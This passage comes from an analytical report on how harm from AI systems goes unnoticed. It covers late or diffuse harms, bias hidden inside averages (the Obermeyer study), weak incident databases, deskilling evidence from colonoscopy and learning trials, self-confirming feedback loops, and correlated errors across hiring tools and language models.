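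These results are more convincing together than separately because the methods rely on different assumptions. But the main outcome was whether the company hired the person, which is another human decision. If interviewers wrongly turned down a good candidate, the data would count that candidate as a poor choice.

The conventional algorithm would also have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. Li and colleagues tested a second algorithm that favoured applicants whose prospects it could predict with less certainty, so that it could learn from the results. This algorithm would have raised the share to 24.3%, and the company would have hired 27% of the people the algorithm chose. An algorithm that learns only from the people it already favours gets little data that could reveal its mistakes about the rest.

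### Harm that comes late or looks like bad luck

When a triage system wrongly sends a patient home, the outcome may not appear until weeks later, in a different hospital. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose heart analysis came back negative in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the negative result had been wrong. The manufacturer investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software. The error came to light only because somebody compared the new scan with the old result. If the patient had died at home, a doctor might have recorded a heart attack and looked no further.

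The software may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had received software updates since approval. An investigator who runs the current version on an old case may get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the software was not at fault.

Small losses are hard to tell from chance even when somebody counts them promptly. In the earlier illustration, a system missed 5 of the 50 serious cases in every 1,000. Suppose an update raises this to 7 on average. A hospital that counts 7 misses can't tell much from that, because the old version would miss 7 or more about 23% of the time by chance. If ten hospitals pooled their counts, they would find about 70 misses where they expected 50, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Each hospital could therefore reasonably blame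 bad luck even though the combined figures showed a real problem. These figures assume that the hospitals find every miss.

Small delays caused by an AI system can go unexplained for years. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots, in 2016. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as many such dispatches as before. According to a 2024 evaluation, officers then arrived later at emergencies that people had phoned in and were less likely to make an arrest. A caller who waited a few extra minutes had no way of knowing that ShotSpotter was the reason. The evaluators found the delay by comparing large numbers of calls.

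### Groups hidden inside an average

One US healthcare algorithm disadvantaged Black patients while doing what its developers had trained it to do. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Because the algorithm predicted these lower costs well, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

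In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues exposed the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital with separate measures of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically put patients forward for a programme of extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

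A patient who never receives an invitation has no error to report, and a doctor who sees patients one at a time would struggle to notice the pattern. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed it either, because predicted costs were close to actual costs for both groups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that researchers cannot detect this kind of bias from the biased outcome alone. They can sometimes find it by comparing that outcome with another measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

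Outsiders can rarely make that comparison for medical AI now on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that manufacturers had reported no assessment of bias for 631 of them. Some manufacturers may have tested for bias without publishing the results.

### When a person signs for the machine's error

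When people approve a machine's error, it can look like an independent human judgement. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that the testing company ETS used to catch people who took English tests on behalf of immigrants to the UK. Whenever the software flagged a recording, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared the test invalid. Although the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years, the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classed the rest as questionable. The UK government cancelled thousands of visas because of these results and began deportations.

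According to the records, two people had confirmed every invalid result. Hoffmann attributes their agreement mainly to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. She adds that such biases are hard to detect in single decisions but become apparent across many. Anyone who had looked at the 97% figure would have had good reason to doubt the software.

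A signature can also hide the pressure behind a decision. In many US states, doctors must consult a prescription database before prescribing certain drugs, and a tool called NarxCare uses it to score each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker emphasises that the score should only inform the doctor. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear losing their licence rely heavily on the score, according to Hoffmann. If a patient in severe pain leaves without a prescription, the medical record shows this as the doctor's decision.

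In the UK Post Office scandal, prosecutors used the signatures of sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, as evidence against them. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that was not AI, in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed that a branch held less money than it should, and the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay the shortfalls. They had to sign off their accounts to keep trading. Some signed figures they did not believe, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters were prosecuted over shortfalls in Horizon's figures, mostly by the Post Office itself.

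The courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. A 1999 law had removed the requirement for prosecutors to prove that it had. Sub-postmasters had little chance of finding evidence of a fault, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults. Many recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem, so each case looked like one person's carelessness or dishonesty.

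The pattern emerged when the sub-postmasters found one another. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, and they formed a campaign group that year. Eventually 555 of them sued, and the lawsuit brought Fujitsu's internal error records into court. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

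The sub-postmasters had complained from the start, but the Post Office treated the harm as theft or bad bookkeeping, so it went unrecorded as a software failure. Arkansas made a similar mistake with an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many lost hours although their health had not changed, and they kept complaining. Hoffmann reports that neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors, which affected more than 19% of recipients, until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Complaints can do little to expose a faulty system if the organisation that receives them presumes the system works.

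### What incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, contained more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used it to identify six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes damage because it doesn't suit its setting. Her examples of integration harm include ShotSpotter.

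Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI errors contributed to 89, more than any other cause. But she warns that the database depends on journalists and so overrepresents incidents that attract attention. It also has no good way to include harm that isn't a distinct event, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI.

Reporting is more formal for medical devices, because US law requires manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Regulators originally designed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

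Babic and colleagues examined the 943 reports for AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so these counts don't show that the two products were the most dangerous. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and both indicated that the device was not the cause. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

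Many reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as one who had used expired test strips, so the database can exaggerate harm as well as miss it.

Some AI errors can't appear in a report about a single patient. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. A doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy has no reason to report a fault, because an 80% chance allows for that. The fault shows only when somebody compares all 100 predictions with the results. Babic and colleagues also point out that doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it, and nobody would report that as a malfunction.

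The people best placed to notice problems file very few of the reports. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, healthcare facilities submit about 0.5% of the reports in the FDA's database and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. The paper suggests that healthcare staff may not know what they are required to report, or how. Researchers also have trouble finding the reports about AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes sorting through reports by hand because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI.

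In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be inferred from a lack of reports. They searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found no reports on 826 of them. Manufacturers had still recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. They had also recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources.

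Reports are therefore useful warnings, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that a device is safe. A recall does not prove that a patient was harmed. The researchers also matched devices by name, so they may have missed some reports. Half of the recalled devices had gone on sale more than 458 days before the recall.

None of these collections can show how often AI causes harm, because they do not record how many times people used each system. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm, but the share of all uses that led to harm is unknown.

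### Telling hidden harm from no harm

How much a lack of reports proves about harm from AI depends on how likely a harmful error is to be reported. A sceptic can fairly object to anyone who treats missing reports as a sign of hidden damage, because unseen harm looks the same as no harm, and the same reasoning could support any fear about AI.

Suppose staff notice 20% of harmful errors, link half of those to the software, and report half of the ones they link. Each harmful error then has a 5% chance of being reported, and there is about a 36% chance that twenty such errors would produce no reports. If each error instead had a 50% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million. The lack of official findings against AI is therefore good evidence that it has not caused a major blackout, but poor evidence that it has not turned away good applicants.

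To find out whether a particular system's harm is going unrecorded, researchers need outcomes that are recorded whatever the system decides and whether or not anyone files a report. Reports alone can mislead, as they did with implanted defibrillators, which are not AI. These devices sometimes shock patients who do not need it. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses an analysis of FDA reports that put the rate of such shocks at 3.5% for a newer type, implanted under the skin, and 0.2% for the type with a wire into the heart. But trials and large registries had found similar rates for both. Doctors had probably reported fewer shocks from the type they knew how to manage. If the same is true of AI, staff could report a system's errors less often as they get used to them, even if the errors remain as common.

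Following up with patients can also reveal errors that a normal evaluation would miss. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a blocked heart artery reopened. Doctors can confirm such a blockage only with an invasive test, which they give to only some patients. Among patients who had the test, the models' AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For patients who had no test, the researchers measured how well the models predicted who would die or have another major heart problem within 30 days. The AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, so the models tended to give lower risk scores to patients who had one of these outcomes than to those who did not.

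Schubert and colleagues trace this reversal to the way doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as their symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a warning sign, which is wrong for untested patients. A hospital that evaluated these models only on tested patients would have had good reason to trust them, and untested patients would have been harmed.

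Some of the drop could come from using a different outcome for the untested patients, since not every missed blockage leads to a major problem within 30 days. But models trained to predict only heart attacks that show up clearly on an ECG reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, so the different outcome is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The researchers ran all the models on past records, so the models did not worsen any patient's care.

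The same kind of search can also produce evidence against hidden harm. The Swedish breast-screening trial and the Kenyan primary care trial both followed patients up, and neither found a sign that AI had made care less safe. Those results are much better evidence of safety than a lack of complaints would be.

Hiring software is harder to test because an employer can't see how the people it never employed would have performed. It can look at the people it hired against the software's advice. If they do about as well as those the software recommended, the software is probably rejecting good applicants. If they do clearly worse, its rejections look sounder. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of job tests, managers who often hired against the test ended up with staff who left sooner, which is evidence against hidden harm in that case. But managers choose these exceptions for their own reasons, so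 the people they hire may not resemble the other rejected applicants. An employer would get a fairer comparison by hiring a few rejected applicants at random.

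## How reliance weakens the skills and data needed to catch errors

To catch a system's mistakes, an organisation needs people who could decide without it, or records that show how its decisions turned out. Long reliance can weaken both. People who rarely decide without the system may lose their skill or never gain it, and a system that influences decisions also influences the data that people later use to judge and retrain it. The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them is fairly good, but the evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker and mixed.

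### The cases automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode operators' skills. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator also has to do the tiring work of watching the automation and take over when it fails. But the machine does the everyday work that used to keep the operator in practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated equipment need more training than before.

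Suppose a triage nurse used to judge 200 patients a week and now approves the system's suggested urgency level for 190. The system could not score the other ten, perhaps because they are confused or speak no English. She has to judge the hardest patients with a twentieth of her former practice. In their guidance, CISA and its partners raise the same concern about grid operators' manual skills.

A nurse who learned triage before AI can lose the skill, while one who starts with AI may never learn it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the second problem "never-skilling". It suggests that never-skilling is harder to notice, because a test for decline can only detect the loss of a skill the person once had.

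### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

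In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, while the doctors got used to the tool.

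The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, although more of them were men, which tends to raise it.

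Some of the other results also count against a large loss of skill. The doctors found 0.063 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination, compared with 0.062 before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The number of adenomas of all kinds fell by a fifth, but that could have been chance. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% before it was introduced. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The drop was also largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

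Even if the drop is real, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill. Three of the researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions, in reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics.

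### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
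|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. This doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by their final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI.

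The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results are still compatible with a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp. The less experienced doctors gained up to two years of ordinary practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese study closer in design to the Polish one, because the hospital installed AI in only half of its examination rooms and kept doing colonoscopies without it in the others. Over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at the start improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered one hospital, included no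 beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by marking so many trivial ones. If so, a doctor could have a good adenoma detection rate while missing more dangerous growths. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may simply have had more cancer.

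These results suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, at least over a few years, but their performance could still drop temporarily on days without AI. Sánchez likewise concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### People who learn with AI

*AI as Teammate* reports no direct evidence that clinical trainees fail to learn skills because of AI. Randomised trials in other fields give better grounds for concern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who used GPT-4 to practise mathematics did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI.

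Even brief help from AI can weaken people's skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in a set of trials with 1,222 participants, using AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. This means a typical person who had used AI would do worse than about two-thirds of those who had not. The drop was mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

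Professionals can learn less too when they use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also reports that software engineers who used AI while learning a new code library scored 17% lower on a quiz about it, without finishing their task significantly faster. But in another experiment, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

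How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from random assignment, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may be more likely to ask for explanations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) came closer to testing it by varying the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Their results with AI also overstated how well they would do alone. A supervisor who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate what the trainee can do without it.

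Some studies have found that medical learners perform better after training with AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a control group even in tests without the guidance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better later performance among endoscopists who had trained with AI, though it covered only six people and used past records. In both studies the learners still had to do the procedure, whereas a trainee who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis can skip the reasoning.

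Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students either correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement. The trial measured immediate mistakes rather than lost learning, but a trainee who never learns to diagnose alone could remain this vulnerable to misleading explanations.

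### When losing a skill is an acceptable price

People give up skills whenever a tool takes over part of their work, and they are often right to. van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilot. An endoscopist who spends less effort on spotting polyps might spend more on inspecting the whole bowel wall. They consider the change unsafe only if an institution fails to maintain the skills people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

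In the earlier illustration, the person is right 85% of the time alone and about 91.8% of the time with the system. Suppose that reliance lowers their unaided accuracy to 79%, and that the system is unavailable for 5% of decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the system then prevents about 642 errors in the 9,500 cases where it works, while the loss of skill adds 30 errors in the other 500. On these rough figures, relying on the system reduces total harm unless the average error in those 500 cases does more than about 21 times as much harm as one in the other 9,500.

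It almost certainly does not for a supermarket's orders, but it might in a grid control room if the system is most likely to fail during a storm or a cyberattack, when one wrong switching operation could black out a city. As Bainbridge pointed out, people may also face the hardest cases alone, so their accuracy could fall well below 79%. A person who loses skill may also catch fewer of the system's mistakes on ordinary days than the 160 in every 10,000 decisions they now catch in the illustration.

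Losing a skill is safest when the tool that replaces it rarely fails, its failures are obvious, and there is time to do the task another way. Calculators meet all these conditions. A triage AI that suggests how urgently patients need care may meet none of them, since a wrong suggestion looks like a right one and the patient may not be able to wait. Regular practice without AI can preserve some of the skill, but it means giving up the system's help during that time.

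### How a low score can confirm itself

Lost skill can make an AI look more useful than it is, because researchers often judge AI by comparing people's results with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. In their own data, doctors found adenomas 2.9 percentage points more often with AI than without it during the same months. If using AI had already made the doctors worse at working alone, some of that difference comes from their lost skill. If the clinics were instead seeing patients with fewer adenomas, the comparison is fair.

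People may also pick up a system's errors. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) cites experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI later repeated its bias when deciding alone. A company that retrained its system on those people's decisions would teach it the same bias again.

A triage system can distort its own data more directly, by changing which patients doctors test. Suppose it underestimates the risk of heart disease in people who report nausea and an aching jaw. Each year a group of hospitals sees 1,000 such patients, of whom 50 have serious heart disease. Before the hospitals had the system, doctors tested 80% of these patients and found 40 of the 50 cases.

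The system gives these patients low scores, so doctors now test only 20% of them and find ten cases of heart disease. The other 40 patients with the disease go home with a diagnosis such as indigestion, and their records show no heart disease. When the hospitals retrain the system on that year's records, only 1% of these patients appear to have had the disease. The new scores are even lower, so doctors test even fewer patients.

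| Illustration: 1,000 patients a year, 50 with serious heart disease | Share tested | Cases found | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 80% | 40 | 4% |
| With the system | 20% | 10 | 1% |
| After retraining | 10% | 5 | 0.5% |

The true rate is 5% throughout, but the records seem to show that the system was right to score these patients low. A doctor who checked the records would have good reason to trust it.

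Results on ordinary accuracy checks can improve for the same reason. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 cases, the system flagged 45 of the 50 serious ones, or 90%. If doctors never diagnose four of the five it missed, the records will show that it flagged 45 of 46, or 98%. If doctors never tested anyone the system had not flagged, the figure would reach 100%.

The loop would usually be weaker in a real hospital. Doctors would test the patients who looked most ill, so they would find more cases than the table assumes. Some of the missed patients would also come back, and a hospital that linked the second visit to the first score could correct its data. Outcomes that people notice without a test, such as deaths, are less likely to be missing from the records than a disease that gets worse slowly.

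These calculations show how the loop could work but not how common it is. The heart models that Schubert and colleagues tested offer empirical evidence for part of it. Models trained only on tested patients were misleading about untested ones, an example of the selective labels problem. But the doctors in that study chose whom to test without the models, so the study cannot show how much further a model in use would distort its own data. The automated ordering system described earlier shows the same loop in a shop, where an empty shelf produces no sales and the forecast falls.

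### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Feedback can also make a good system look bad, because when staff act on a warning and prevent an outcome, the record shows that the outcome never happened. Suppose the same 1,000 cases are hospital patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate from sepsis without early treatment. The system flags 140 patients, including 45 of the 50. Nurses respond to every flag, and early treatment prevents 30 of the 45 from deteriorating.

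| Illustration: 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on the flags | Treatment prevents 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get worse | 45 of 140 (32%) | 15 of 140 (11%) |
| Unflagged patients who get worse | 5 of 860 | 5 of 860 |
| Share of worsening patients who had a flag | 90% | 75% |

The warnings that helped the 30 patients now count as false alarms, so the system looks less accurate the better the treatment works. A hospital might switch it off for poor accuracy, or nurses might start to ignore it, even though it was helping their patients.

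Retraining could do similar damage. In the new records, patients with the warning signs have an 11% risk of getting worse instead of 32%, because treatment lowered their risk. A model trained on these records would predict the recorded outcomes accurately, but it would give such patients lower scores. If nurses then treated fewer of them early, more would get worse.

The two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose treatment prevents those 30 cases, and staff also fail to recognise sepsis in four of the five patients the system missed. The records then show 16 patients who got worse from sepsis, 15 of whom had a flag. The calculated detection rate is 94%, close to the true 90%, even though the records leave out the 30 patients the system helped and four of the five it missed.

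## How small errors add up across many deployments

Small errors can add up because AI systems make so many decisions. Errors can also do more damage when different organisations' systems make the same mistakes, since one person may lose every opportunity or every safety margin may fail at once. Damage in one sector might also leave others less able to cope. There is good evidence that AI systems share mistakes, but the idea that harm from over-trust spreads between sectors is still largely conjecture.

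### Counting by volume

The simplest estimate of total harm multiplies three numbers:

total added harm = decisions × added errors per decision × average loss per error

Added errors are the errors people make with the system minus the errors they would have made without it. The figure is negative if the system prevents more errors than it causes.

A tiny error rate can affect many people. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If over-trust in an answer seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm about 36,000 people a year. That rate is hypothetical, but no user or doctor could detect one that low from their own experience.

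*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the study of 4 million job applications described earlier, used data from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, the software scored 4,197,168 applications to 156 employers. It did not recommend about 1.75 million of them (42%), and employers typically rejected those applicants.

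The researchers did not measure whether the software's judgements were right, so the other two numbers in the formula are guesses.

| Illustration: 4.2 million applications | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added wrong rejections per 1,000 applications | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Total added wrong rejections | 4,200 | 42,000 | 168,000 |
| Extra weeks out of work per wrong rejection | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
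| Total extra weeks out of work | 210 | 10,500 | 168,000 |

The high estimate is 800 times the low one, and even the low one may be too high. The highest error rate in the table matches the 400 new errors per 10,000 decisions in the earlier illustration, but the system in that illustration also prevented 1,076 errors. If pymetrics had the same net effect, it would have reduced errors by about 284,000.

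The average loss is also hard to define. Each position received about 2,400 applications, so most applicants the software recommended did not get the job either. Someone wrongly rejected usually loses a small chance of work, and when they lose the job itself, another applicant gets it. The average is also the same whether a thousand people each lose a day or one of them loses nearly three years.

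### When errors fall on the same people

Suppose a suitable candidate applies to ten employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If they all use one tool that gives every employer the same answer, that chance rises to 30%.

| Illustration: ten applications | Independent judgements | One shared tool |
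|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong rejections | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that no employer rejects her | 2.8% | 70% |
| Chance that every employer rejects her | 0.0006% | 30% |

The volume formula gives the same total in both cases. But with a shared tool, most applicants are never wrongly rejected, while the rest are wrongly rejected by every employer that uses it.

Employers can get a similar result with ten different tools that have the same weakness. Suppose one suitable applicant in ten has an unusual career, and each tool rejects these applicants 90% of the time and the others about 23% of the time. Each tool still rejects 30% of suitable applicants on average, but the chance that all ten reject a suitable applicant is 3.5%, almost 6,000 times higher than if their errors were unrelated.

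Correlation also matters when errors are added together. Suppose each of 25 areas in a power grid has its own demand forecast, and each forecast's error has a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 40 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √25 × 40 = 200 MW. It rises to 25 × 40 = 1,000 MW if the errors are identical, because none cancel. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the areas share the 600 MW reserve from the earlier illustration.

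| Illustration: 25 forecasts | Standard deviation of the total error | Chance that demand exceeds the forecast by more than 600 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 200 MW | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 482 MW | 11% |
| Identical errors | 1,000 MW | 27% |

Even a weak correlation more than doubles the standard deviation of the total error and raises the chance of such a shortfall from 0.1% to 11%. Correlation can arise without AI, since an unexpectedly hot evening can make 25 unrelated forecasts too low, but a shared model or shared data could add to it.

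Errors about people rarely cancel in this way. Giving one patient too high an urgency does nothing for another whose urgency is too low.

### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring

When several companies adopt the same algorithm, they may hire worse people overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each company's own judgement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple market in which two companies each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each company can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both companies the same ranking. The company that goes second hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

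A committee that has to hire two people could take the top two from today's ranking, or take the first and rank the rest again tomorrow. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under some natural models of ranking errors, ranking again gives a better second hire on average. Two companies with their own rankings get this benefit automatically, but they lose it if they share an algorithm.

Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either company. A company's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, the average value of the person a company hires is as follows.

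| Illustration | Company uses its own ranking | Company uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.38 |
| Rival uses the algorithm | 6.14 | 6.18 |

A company gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both switch, each averages 6.18 instead of 6.21. The algorithm is more accurate, so neither company has over-trusted it, and calibrated trust would not prevent the loss.

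The loss in this example is under 1%, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both companies better off. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which defends shared algorithms against many of their critics, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe the gap in the original model as modest and limited to particular conditions. They also cite a proof that when companies choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best achievable, and usually much closer to the best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". These results measure the total quality of hires, so they provide little information about the harm to a person whom every company rejects.

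### How often language models make the same mistakes

Tests of language models suggest that when employers or hospitals buy AI from different companies, its errors are still related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models tested on questions with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

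Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would share more errors than random choice predicts. A faulty answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for tempting answers. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions and used the other models' answers to estimate how often each pair would coincide by chance.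 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, shared errors still averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Models therefore share more errors than tempting answers explain, but the excess is fairly modest.

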